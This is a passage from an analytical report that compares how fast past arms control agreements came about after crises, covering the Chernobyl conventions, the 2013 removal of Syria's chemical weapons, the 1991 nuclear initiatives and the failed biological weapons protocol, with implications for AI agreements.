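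On 11 August experts from seven countries, including France, India and Japan, proposed that the convention cover every nuclear accident under a party's jurisdiction. Iran wanted to name weapons and weapons tests explicitly. The American expert argued that accidents with weapons did not endanger public health enough to need detailed rules, and cited national security. Until the day before the meeting ended, his instructions were to oppose any reference to weapons activities, "whether implicit or explicit". India's expert replied that if weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, the owners would have virtually nothing to report. The Iranian expert complained that two countries, which he did not name, had blocked the wider versions.

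On the last day the chairman, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom, proposed a new Article 3 under which parties "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. Legally this adds almost nothing, since any government may already report an accident. The proposal worked because the nuclear powers supplemented it with promises. The American expert said his country would voluntarily report all accidents with effects across borders, and the British, Chinese and Soviet experts said much the same of their governments. The chairman asked the nuclear powers to confirm this in September, and according to the Los Angeles Times all five did. Spain had repeatedly said it would not join a convention without its proposals, and Iran had said it would block consensus. Both gave way, and the Spanish expert cited the nuclear powers' statements as his reason.

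The negotiators in Moscow had dealt with the non-aggression pact in a similar way in 1963, by leaving it to a paragraph in the communiqué. The nuclear powers' declarations went further, because they promised action. But they are weaker than a treaty duty, because no other country can seek arbitration if a government keeps quiet. The Indian expert called the drafts "flawed by congenital defects" but did not block them.

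The treaty covers some military activity. It applies to any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including reactors on warships, and to plants that make or process nuclear fuel for any purpose. The Swiss expert noted that no earlier multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities in this way.

### Liability and safety standards took longer

Chernobyl raised two other questions that the 1986 conventions did not address. One was who should pay for the damage. West European governments estimated their losses, mostly from contaminated food, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet government refused to consider compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that international law had no mechanism for deciding who was liable.

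Luxembourg had no reactors, but one of the world's largest nuclear plants was just across its border. Its expert found it unacceptable that a country could cause an accident, help a neighbour deal with the effects and then charge the neighbour for the help. He thought his government very unlikely to sign the assistance convention. According to Watanabe's lists, Luxembourg had signed only the notification convention by August 1987.

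Two liability treaties already existed, the Paris Convention of 1960 for western industrial countries and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which was open to all. Both made the operator of a plant liable up to a limit. The Soviet Union belonged to neither. In March 1987 an IAEA committee decided to concentrate on a Joint Protocol linking the two conventions, and to treat the liability of states as a longer-term possibility. Governments adopted the protocol in September 1988, 29 months after the accident, but it did not make the Soviet Union pay for Chernobyl.

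The other question was whether countries should have to meet common safety standards for their reactors. Blix said in September 1986 that the agency would consider mandatory minimum standards. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Treaties and Conventions* dates the Convention on Nuclear Safety to 17 June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. The convention was the first binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations, according to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*.

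The lack of a prepared text only partly explains why liability and safety took two years and eight years, when the subjects that had one took five months. Neither had a draft treaty ready, but both had earlier material to build on. The liability conventions had been in force since 1968 and 1977, and the agency had its own voluntary safety guides, several of which the circulars of 1984 and 1985 cite. Governments had not agreed, however, on who should bear large costs or how far other countries could dictate the design and running of a reactor. A draft written in 1984 would have given them a place to begin, but they would still have had to argue over those questions.

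### Treaties that asked for little

The notification and assistance conventions were probably quick partly because they asked very little of their parties. A country that receives a request for help must answer promptly, but it may refuse. Belgium, Brazil and the United States welcomed the fact that the agreements would not require more money for the IAEA. Nobody inspects the parties to check that they comply. Blix himself called the notification convention "the common denominator that was achievable today".

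Most governments also wanted the same result, which is rare in arms control. At the special session one delegate said that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake and that Chernobyl had dealt it a near-fatal blow. The Italian expert doubted that his country could go on developing nuclear power without public support. Governments with reactors needed to show voters a result before the end of the year, and a treaty on early warning was an easy way to do that.

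The rules' light burden cannot fully explain the treaties, however, because the same rules would have been no more burdensome in 1984, when governments had them on paper and chose to leave them voluntary. Chernobyl changed what governments were willing to sign, much as Khrushchev's change of position did for the test ban. Without such a shock, guidelines can become law slowly, as an older IAEA case shows. The agency issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1972. Governments adopted a convention on the subject in 1979, and it entered into force only in February 1987. That treaty did require more of its parties, who had to make theft and sabotage serious crimes under their own laws.

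The guidelines probably saved less time than the five-month timetable suggests. The two groups that prepared the assistance guidelines met for ten days in all, though nearly two years passed between the Board's request and publication. Without them, the secretariat could have assembled a draft in the summer of 1986 from the 1967 models and the European agreements. But the experts would have had to work out the list of information, the command of foreign teams and the rules on costs in the same four weeks in which they were arguing about weapons. They might have missed the September session, or brought only one treaty to it. A delay of weeks or a few months seems likely, and by then ministers might have been less eager to sign.

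## Syria's chemical weapons in 2013: an existing treaty and equipment built in advance

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. On 27 September, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban on these weapons, turned the framework into a binding decision, and the UN Security Council backed it the same night with Resolution 2118. The period from the attack to the resolution was 37 days, eight fewer than the hotline delegates of 1963 needed to write their memorandum.

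After Chernobyl, governments had to turn voluntary guidelines into treaties, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already existed in 2013. Syria was one of the few countries that had not joined it.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention supplied

The Chemical Weapons Convention took far longer to negotiate than any other text in these cases. Governments began discussing chemical weapons in Geneva in the late 1960s, set up a working group in 1980, finished the text in 1992 and signed it in January 1993. The convention entered into force in 1997. It established a permanent inspectorate, which the ban on biological weapons still lacks because governments never agreed on a verification protocol.

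OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the decision of 27 September, is only four pages long because most of the rules it needed were already in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It takes its definition of a chemical weapon from Article II, the duty to declare stocks and facilities from Article III, and the procedure for reporting violations to the United Nations from Article VIII. An existing annex covers the handling of confidential information.

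Two short paragraphs in the Convention about countries that join late probably saved the most time. The Convention gave its original members ten years, until 2007, to destroy their weapons. A country that joined later had to destroy its weapons as soon as possible, and the OPCW's Executive Council would set the "order of destruction and procedures for stringent verification". The Council could therefore write a special timetable for Syria without amending the treaty. The Americans and Russians knew this. The first principle in their framework, which Churkin and Power (2013) sent to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives*, is that the decision should rest on these two paragraphs.

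Syria handed in its accession papers on 14 September. The Convention would not fully bind it until 14 October, but Syria promised to apply it provisionally at once, and no member objected. The decision also let the OPCW rehire inspectors whose terms had recently ended, which was much quicker than training new ones.

### A year of talks without a plan

American and Russian officials had been discussing Syria's stockpile since 2012, expecting that someone would have to deal with it once the civil war ended. According to the US State Department's *Background Briefing in Geneva* (2013), experts from the two national security councils had met about five times in the previous year. In *The Right People and the Right Question*, Countryman (2023), who led the American side of the working group on how to move and destroy the weapons, remembers two or three meetings.

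These meetings did not produce a draft agreement. Shortly before the Geneva talks, the Russian ambassador in Washington brought over two pages of what an American official called "useful ideas", and the Americans had some of their own. But "no one had a full-blown plan", the official said. The two governments arranged the Geneva meeting in 24 hours and wrote the framework there in about two and a half days.

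The earlier meetings had produced a document called the "universal matrix", which the framework uses as the basis for a plan of action. The meetings also made it easier to agree on what Syria had. In Geneva the Americans presented their intelligence, the Russians had little to add, and both sides settled on about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, the ingredients for making agents.

The United States had also helped Russia secure and destroy Soviet weapons since the 1990s under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programmes, and had helped pay for some of Russia's chemical weapons destruction plants. Hanna Notte, who interviewed officials on both sides, counts the memory of these programmes among the reasons the two countries could cooperate over Syria.

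### The mobile plant

The US Army had already built a machine for destroying Syria's chemicals, although Syria had not yet agreed to give them up. On 27 December 2012, a Pentagon advisory committee asked what equipment could destroy liquid chemical agents in a remote and possibly dangerous place and be available within six to twelve months. Blades's *Field Deployable Hydrolysis System Design and Deployment* describes how Army engineers chose hydrolysis, which breaks a chemical down with water, because it was the only method they could demonstrate in time. They showed a working prototype on 27 June 2013, eight weeks before the Ghouta attack.

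The engineers could finish the transportable plant in six months because the chemistry was already established. An Army plant in Maryland had destroyed 1,621 tonnes of mustard agent by hydrolysis between 2003 and 2005, and the engineers reused two of its surplus reactor vessels. They had to fit the factory process into frames the size of 20-foot shipping containers, and they added generators, water heaters, air filters and a laboratory so that a crew could set up the equipment within ten days of arriving at a site.

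Syria kept most of its sarin in binary form, as two ingredients to be mixed shortly before use. One was an alcohol, which is easy to burn. The other, known as DF, is a phosphorus compound with two fluorine atoms. In the plant, workers pumped DF into a titanium reactor of about 8,300 litres and mixed it with water. The water stripped off the fluorine atoms one after the other, leaving acids that cannot be used as a weapon. Sodium hydroxide then made the mixture less acidic so that it could be stored. Destroying mustard agent took water heated to as much as 90 °C and about three hours a batch.

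The Edgewood Chemical Biological Center (2013), the Army laboratory that led the work, reported that the plant could treat 5 to 25 tonnes of chemicals a day and destroy 99.9 per cent of them. The main drawback was the waste, which was still hazardous and took up five to fourteen times the volume of the original chemicals. But commercial plants could dispose of it because it was no longer a weapon.

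### Why the destruction took place at sea

The Army had planned to run six of these plants at two or three sites inside Syria. The Geneva negotiators preferred to take the most dangerous chemicals out of the country, but they could not decide where to send them. Russia had its own destruction plants but refused to take the chemicals, saying its law forbade importing chemical weapons. Countryman pointed out that President Putin could probably change the law. The Americans thought the United States was too far away, and Countryman admits that a shipment there would have run into the same bureaucratic problems as in many other countries.

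When no other country volunteered, American officials put two of the plants on the *Cape Ray*, a government cargo ship. The ship had plenty of water and was easier to guard than a site on land, and no government had to accept chemical weapons on its soil. Conventional destruction plants were large fixed buildings, so the ship could be used only because these plants were container-sized.

The engineers still had to adapt the equipment for use on a ship. They braced it against vibration and sloshing liquid, enclosed the reactors in a filtered room, and set limits on how far the ship could roll before work had to stop. They also built a system for moving tanks that weighed over 3,600 kilograms through aisles about two and a half metres wide.

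### What had to be new

The Convention's ordinary timetable was far too slow for a country at war. The United States and Russia had promised in 1997 to destroy their stocks, and neither had finished by 2013. The table compares the usual time limits with those for Syria.

| Step | Usual limit under the Convention | Limit for Syria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list of weapons and sites | None | A week from 14 September 2013 | Sent on 19 September |
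| Full declaration | 30 days after entry into force | 30 days after the decision | Sent, but incomplete |
| Destruction of production and filling equipment | Ten years | 1 November 2013 | Declared equipment disabled by 31 October |
| Elimination of everything else | Ten years | First half of 2014 | *Cape Ray* finished on 17 August 2014; last declared chemicals destroyed by January 2016; undeclared weapons found in 2026 |

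The final deadline was a rough compromise between two estimates. Countryman asked the military logistics experts on each side how fast the job could be done if money and equipment were no obstacle. The American said six months and the Russian said twelve, so he proposed nine. The *Cape Ray*'s crew finished their share after eleven months, and the OPCW did not announce the destruction of the last declared chemicals until January 2016.

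Inspectors also needed wider powers. The Convention's routine inspections cover sites a country has declared, and another government must request a "challenge inspection" of any other place. The decision of 27 September gave OPCW staff the "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites" in Syria. It required them to visit any further site a member government identified, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted.

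Sending the chemicals abroad raised a legal problem because the Convention forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. Resolution 2118 solved it by authorising governments to acquire, transport and destroy Syria's chemical weapons.

Notte found that the negotiators quickly agreed on most issues, but argued over the timetable, whether Syria could convert production sites into aircraft hangars, and enforcement. The Americans wanted a reference to Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Russians would not approve force in advance. The two governments agreed in the framework that the Council "should" impose Chapter VII measures if Syria broke the rules, and the Council decided in Resolution 2118 to do so. But the Council would still have to vote on any measure, and Russia could veto it. Like the vague withdrawal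 clause of 1963, this wording let each side sign without giving up its position.

The OPCW decision states that it sets no precedent. This made it easier for other governments to accept such intrusive inspections in Syria, because they were not agreeing to undergo the same inspections themselves.

### From the framework to the last tonne

The *Cape Ray* left the United States on 27 January 2014 and waited for its cargo. Syria had to move its chemicals by road through a war zone to the port of Latakia, where other countries' ships collected them. Countryman recalls that the Russians sometimes made excuses for the delays but kept pressing the Syrians to meet the schedule. The last containers left Latakia on 23 June, and the *Cape Ray* took on 78 containers of chemicals on 2 July, two days after the deadline for destroying everything.

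From 7 July to 17 August the crew destroyed 580 tonnes of DF and 20 tonnes of mustard agent, an average of about 14 tonnes a day. The total was nearly half of Syria's declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes. Other governments and commercial companies dealt with most of the rest.

As things turned out, the Army's early start probably did not bring forward the date of destruction. The prototype took 182 days from the first request, and fitting the ship took another 56. Had the engineers begun on 14 September 2013 and worked at the same pace, the *Cape Ray* could have sailed around 10 May 2014. By then Syria had shipped out more than 90 per cent of its declared chemicals, but the last consignment left six weeks later, and the *Cape Ray* took on no chemicals until July.

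The equipment mattered more in Geneva, where the American experts could describe a machine they had already run. By Countryman's account, they won over "very skeptical" Russian colleagues. Without the machine, the negotiators could not have said where the weapons would go after leaving Syria or how they would be destroyed, and might have had to accept slower destruction inside the country. Equipment for verifying an AI agreement might likewise be most useful during the talks, as evidence that the parties can carry out what they promise.

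### What Syria kept

The framework relied on Syria to declare its weapons programme honestly. In September 2013 the United States believed at least 45 sites were connected with the programme, but the American and Russian experts agreed only on the amounts and types of chemicals and did not compare lists of sites. Syria declared 26 locations. The OPCW now suspects about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

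Since 2014, the OPCW has been unable to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and chemical attacks continued. A joint team of UN and OPCW investigators, set up in 2015, found both Syrian government forces and the Islamic State group responsible for some of the attacks. Russia then blocked renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018, the OPCW's members created a new team to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. The Security Council never imposed the Chapter VII measures it had promised.

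Inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, visited Damascus in February 2025 and spoke of "eleven years of obstruction" by the old government. His inspectors visited a dozen sites that March and April. By January 2026 the OPCW again had a continuous presence in Syria, and by March it had begun a full inventory of the old programme.

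In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's delegation to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those the Assad government had dropped on Ltamenah in 2017, and 25 surface-to-surface munitions of the kind used at Ghouta. The delegation also announced 18 arrests, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026).

Governments disagreed about what the discovery meant. UN News reports in *Syria* that the British delegate told the Security Council in June that it was further proof Assad had tried to deceive the world. The Russian delegate objected to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". France warned that the extent of the hidden programme was only beginning to emerge.

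Syria has resumed destroying chemical weapons on a small scale. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs in August, the first declared chemical weapons Syria had destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report adds that in early November inspectors identified what is probably equipment for producing or using such weapons.

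Even small quantities of sarin can kill many people, so the quantities found so far matter despite being a small fraction of the 1,300 tonnes Syria declared. American experts estimated that five to eight kilograms of sarin had killed about 1,000 people at Ghouta. Eight kilograms is less than 0.001 per cent of the declared stock, so Syria could have given up almost everything and still kept enough for many more attacks.

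Slower talks may not have prevented this. A government determined to hide weapons could have hidden them through two years of negotiations, and Syria could have used more of its stock while it still held all of it. The decision already gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, so the rules were not the main weakness. Inspectors got the access they needed only when Damascus had a government that wanted them to find what was hidden.

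### The threat of force

President Barack Obama had warned Syria in 2012 against using chemical weapons, and after Ghouta he prepared to attack. In early September 2013, Secretary of State John Kerry told a reporter who had asked him a question that Assad could avoid a strike by giving up his weapons. "But he isn't about to do it, and it can't be done, obviously," Kerry added, according to a newspaper account reposted by Derechos. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea, and Syria applied to join the Convention within days.

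Notte considers credible coercion the most important reason for the agreement. One of the Russian diplomats she interviewed said that the Assad government "had a gun to its head". The terms support her view. Assad had demanded on Russian television that the United States stop arming his opponents, but he went ahead with the agreement even though the Americans refused to discuss this demand.

Syria had also been free to join the Convention for twenty years and had not done so. The text did not change between 20 August and 14 September, so it cannot explain why Assad changed his mind in those weeks. The Western test ban draft of 1962 has much the same limitation as an explanation.

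Coercion can produce disarmament without a ready treaty. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical weapons while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the Convention. The UN had to create an inspection body, and destroying the declared weapons took about three years. The comparison is rough, because bombing had damaged Iraq's stocks and, unlike Syria's, they were not shipped abroad. But it suggests that in 2013 the threat of force led Syria to accept disarmament, and the Convention and its inspectorate allowed the work to start within weeks.

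The threat of American bombing had less effect after Syria signed the treaty. The United States could bomb Assad's forces if he refused to sign, but nobody could threaten him over weapons they did not know he had. Russia, which could put pressure on Assad because he depended on it, had agreed to the removal of the declared stock but was much less willing to help find the rest.

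## Three cases that count against the idea

The test ban, the nuclear accident conventions and the disarmament of Syria all went faster because some of the work was already done. Three cases in the list of crises below fit that pattern badly. In 1991 two presidents withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons within weeks and without a treaty. In 2001 governments had a complete protocol for verifying compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and a deadly anthrax attack did not revive it. After inspectors found a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA needed almost six years to get the inspection powers it wanted.

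### Withdrawals by announcement in 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but it left the American government unsure who would control the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons in a year's time. The short-range weapons were the most worrying. They included artillery shells, mines and missile warheads. Many were small enough to steal, and the army kept some in republics that were moving towards independence. The START treaty, which the two countries had signed on 31 July after nine years of talks, covered only long-range weapons.

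On 27 September, 37 days after the coup failed, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and all the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make this a condition. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a very similar list that also included nuclear mines and some warheads on air defence missiles. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then in charge of Russia's weapons, confirmed and extended these promises.

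The promises of 1991 and 1992 covered more warheads than any arms control treaty had removed. The United States was to destroy about 3,000 weapons, roughly 2,000 of them shells and missile warheads. The Soviet part was much larger, but nobody in the West knew how large. Estimates of the Soviet stock of tactical warheads ran from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, and on the higher estimates the promises would have eliminated more than half of it.

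Susan Koch, a former American arms control official, stresses in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) how few people wrote the American package and how little time they had. Bush asked his advisers for new ideas at a National Security Council meeting on 5 September, 22 days before the speech announcing the package. They worked in secret and told the main allies only shortly before the speech.

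However, they had earlier work to build on. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had ordered a study of whether the army could give up its nuclear artillery. The heads of the armed services opposed the idea, as did the civilian officials under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, and Powell dropped it. After the coup he brought it back, and this time the services agreed. NATO had also said in July 1990 that it would offer to remove its nuclear shells from Europe if the Soviet Union did the same, and Bush had already cancelled a new shell and a new short-range missile.

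The groundwork was a staff study and a few public positions rather than a draft agreement. It resembles the preparation for the hotline more than that for the test ban. Bush's advisers learned from the study that the army could manage without the weapons, and they could hardly have done that part of the work in three weeks. No one had to write a definition of an artillery shell in two languages or decide how a party could withdraw.

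In his speech, Bush also proposed that the two countries negotiate an ordinary treaty to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads each. They signed it, as START II, in January 1993. The US Senate approved it in 1996 and the Russian parliament in 2000, but the parliament set conditions that the United States never met, and the treaty did not enter into force. By 2000, the American shells and missile warheads had been out of Europe for eight years. The comparison is not quite fair to treaties, because large missiles with several warheads were the core of the Soviet force, while the short-range weapons had lost most of their purpose. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July 1991, and Germany was united, so a shell fired from its west would have landed on friendly territory.

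The method worked because each president was giving orders about his own weapons. Bush needed neither a Senate vote nor a Soviet signature, and he thought the United States would be better off without these weapons even if Gorbachev did nothing. A government that insisted on being sure its rival was also disarming could not have acted this way.

### What nobody could check

Neither president said how many weapons he had, and neither offered inspections. The withdrawals went quickly. By May 1992 the last Soviet tactical weapons outside Russia had reached Russian territory, and on 2 July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. Destruction was harder to verify, because satellites could not show whether workers in a guarded store were taking warheads apart, and the two sides had never agreed on how many warheads each had at the start.

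In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises on the weapons of its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the initiatives had been a gesture of goodwill and that Russia had no obligation to report on them, which was legally correct. When the US Senate approved the New START treaty in 2010, it asked the president to seek talks on tactical weapons within a year, but none took place. In 2018 the American government said that Russia was violating the initiatives. In 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had sent the last Soviet ones away in 1992. Outside estimates now put the Russian stock at between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads, and nobody can narrow the range much.

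It is still hard to argue that Bush should have waited for a verified treaty. Inspectors would have had to count warheads in storage, which no American–Soviet agreement had attempted. START counted mainly missiles, bombers and submarines. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, 81 days after his speech. Talks on verification would barely have started by then, and the weapons would have been in several new countries instead of one. The lack of verification did little harm in the first year, when the aim was to move the weapons to safe places, but it did more harm later, once the two governments no longer trusted each other and had no record to consult.

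So a government can make a fast and very large arms reduction without any text for the other side to sign. This weakens the claim that speed depends on prepared treaties, but only for steps that a government is willing to take alone.

### A complete protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but provides no inspectors to verify compliance. In September 1991 its members asked a group of government experts whether verification was feasible. The experts met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, including studying scientific publications, satellite photography, interviews with staff, sampling, and instruments left permanently in a plant. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could strengthen confidence that countries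 were complying.

This result was vaguer than the one the seismologists had produced in 1958 because biological weapons production is hard to detect. A tank used to grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. A dangerous quantity fits into a small room, and the staff can sterilise the equipment before an inspector arrives. The experts therefore could not promise to detect violations above a certain size, whereas the test ban experts had done so for explosions above five kilotons. Governments could read the report as support for a protocol or as a warning that one would never work well.

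A special conference in September 1994 set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which began meeting in Geneva in January 1995. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the delegates began working from a rolling text in the summer of 1997. They made substantial progress on the system's structure, then stalled on several key disputes.

The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to finish the text himself. He consulted the delegations privately for months. Around the February 2001 session, he gave them written elements for almost the whole protocol, as *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes. On 30 March he issued a complete draft that replaced each remaining bracket with his own compromise.

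The draft was 210 pages long (Rissanen 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). It would require countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits to them, and accept an investigation if another member accused them of a violation. Most of the wording came from years of negotiation, but the solutions to the hardest disputes were Tóth's, and no government had yet accepted them. The delegates' next session ended with applause on 11 May, and they were due to finish before the convention's review conference in November.

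### The American refusal and the replies to it

The new George W. Bush administration had meanwhile reviewed the protocol. When the last session opened on 23 July, delegates for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating countries said that Tóth's draft should be the basis for a decision. Pearson, Dando and Sims write in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that two more joined them on the morning of 25 July, before the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, spoke.

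In his *Statement by the United States to the Ad Hoc Group* (2001), Mahley recalled that the United States had taken part in all 23 earlier sessions, over some six and a half years. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, he now rejected the draft protocol and said the United States could not support it "even with changes". His main objections were that it would not make compliance easier to verify and would "do little" to deter countries that wanted biological weapons. American officials also feared that inspectors would expose trade secrets of the drug and biotechnology industries and details of the army's work on defences against germ weapons, and that other countries would use the protocol to attack Western controls on the export of biological equipment.

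The first objection was the most serious, and the protocol's supporters largely accepted the facts behind it. They replied that the Americans were applying the wrong test. No system could prove that a country had no biological weapons, they argued, but declarations, visits and the chance of an investigation would make a government less certain that it could hide a programme. A cheat would have to invent a plausible cover for each site and keep it up in front of foreign specialists. Nobody had run such a system, so whether it would deter a determined government is a matter of judgement.

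The supporters had a better case on secrets. The draft let the host country limit what visitors saw, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention were already visiting American chemical plants. Some of the weaknesses the Americans complained of had come from concessions to American industry and the Defense Department. Every limit that protected a laboratory's secrets also made a visit less likely to find anything.

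Some Americans with long experience of the subject wanted to accept the protocol despite its flaws. James Leonard, a former ambassador who testified at the same congressional hearing as Mahley on 10 July 2001, admitted its "clear imperfections" but said that completing it would still benefit American security (quoted in the introduction to Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). An article published by the Arms Control Association before the decision had called rejection "a stunning mistake".

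The remaining governments could have continued without the United States, as governments meeting in Bonn had done that July when they agreed on rules for the Kyoto climate protocol. Rissanen (2001), in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*, reported that by early August the delegates in Geneva had decided not to "do a Kyoto". A system that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry and largest biodefence programme would have started badly. The talks then collapsed, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

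The protocol may have been further from completion than the count of 50 countries suggests. Supporting a draft as the basis for a decision does not mean accepting every article, and the group worked by consensus. Several countries that wanted looser export controls or weaker inspections had not given up their demands, and they might have blocked the text in August if the United States had not already done so in July.

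### After the anthrax letters

Eight weeks after Mahley's speech, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and then to two senators. The first were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The post office closed sorting centres, Congress cleared its buildings, and for several weeks biological weapons were among the most discussed subjects in the world.

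Conditions were nearly ideal for an advocate waiting for an opportunity. The shock concerned the weapons that the protocol covered, whereas the Cuban crisis was not about nuclear tests. A 210-page text was ready, and the convention's members already had a conference scheduled for 19 November.

The American government did respond with proposals for the convention. On 1 November Bush called on its members to make germ weapons a crime under national law, tighten the security of dangerous organisms, draw up a code of conduct for scientists and give the United Nations a procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. He did not return to the protocol. At the conference, the American delegation accused Iraq, North Korea and several other countries of having biological weapons programmes. On the last day, 7 December, it proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other delegations were outraged,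 and Tóth, who was also presiding over this meeting, suspended it for a year to keep it from failing. When the delegates returned in November 2002, they agreed only to hold annual meetings on a few subjects, such as national laws and disease surveillance.

The attack probably strengthened the American position. The administration had said in July that the protocol would not stop people who wanted such weapons, and it would not have stopped someone from mailing spores. Investigators later concluded that the spores came from the US Army's biodefence laboratory and that one of its scientists, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial, and in 2011 a scientific panel found that the evidence from the spores alone did not prove their origin. The United States would presumably have declared the laboratory under the protocol, but visitors would have had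 little chance of noticing a missing flask.

Biodefence also grew much larger after 2001, which gave the government more to keep from foreign inspectors. A law that Bush signed in June 2002 tightened control of dangerous germs and funded drugs and vaccines. This fits Friedman's remark about the ideas that are lying around. The crisis made governments act, and officials in Washington picked up the idea of national defence against germs, which had its own advocates and plans.

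This case does the most damage to the hope that a finished text will be adopted when the right moment comes. It is more damaging than the 1962 draft of the comprehensive test ban, which left one important number blank, because Tóth's draft had no blanks. The American government had examined his draft carefully and decided against it. The administration had refused it in July, publicly and without conditions, so it would have had to explain a reversal in October. A less complete text might even have survived better, since the Americans could have asked for changes instead of refusing the whole, but that is speculation, and Mahley's words about changes are evidence against it.

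### What the inspectors had missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors much wider rights there than they had in any other country. They found that Iraq had been trying to build a bomb for years, by several methods at once, and that some of the work had gone on next to buildings that IAEA inspectors had visited before the war.

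*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, explains how this could happen. At the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a laboratory for making fuel. Inspectors went only to agreed measuring points in those facilities. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq also had larger undeclared plants elsewhere in the country.

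The rules helped Iraq conceal the programme. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate but did not have to report it in detail, because the material was not yet pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. It did not have to report workshops that made centrifuge parts, because they held no uranium. Countries that sold it specialised equipment did not have to tell the agency. And a government did not have to describe a new nuclear plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could build almost all of the plant in secret and still comply.

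Governments had negotiated the model agreement behind these rules over nine months in 1970 and 1971, and had deliberately limited what inspectors could do, to protect their industries and keep costs down. Inspectors working under the model could reliably check that declared material stayed where it should, but they had little help in finding anything a government had left out of its declaration.

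### Measures the agency could take at once

Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked for "sharper teeth" in 1991. His staff began with powers the agency already had. In November they sent the Board of Governors two proposals. One was to use "special inspections", which the agency rarely carried out, although existing agreements allowed them at undeclared places. The other was to require design information as soon as a government decided to build a plant.

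The Board accepted both in February 1992, about seven months after the scale of the Iraqi programme became clear. Neither needed a new treaty. The 180-day rule, for example, was in the detailed arrangements attached to each agreement, which the agency and the country could change by agreement. Some governments complained that early designs would be trivial or costly to collect, and the secretariat revised its proposal once so that countries could submit the information in stages. The Board also said it expected special inspections only "on rare occasions".

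A year later, Blix tried to use the reaffirmed right in North Korea. Samples from the country did not match its account of how much plutonium it had produced, and American satellite pictures showed two places that looked like disguised waste stores. Blix demanded a special inspection of both. The agency had carried out only one before, in Romania, at the request of a government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which could not make it open the sites either. The agency had formal authority and had used its evidence well, but it was still unable to inspect the sites.

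Agreeing on how to report exports took longer, even though the reporting was voluntary. In January 1992 the secretariat proposed that governments report trade, production and stocks of nuclear material and of sensitive equipment, and that inspectors check the reports. Canada, the United States and others doubted that the checks would be worth their cost, and developing countries disliked using an equipment list drawn up by a group of exporters they did not belong to. The secretariat had dropped production, stocks and routine checks by the time the Board approved the scheme early in 1993, so governments reported only trade in nuclear material and exports of listed equipment.

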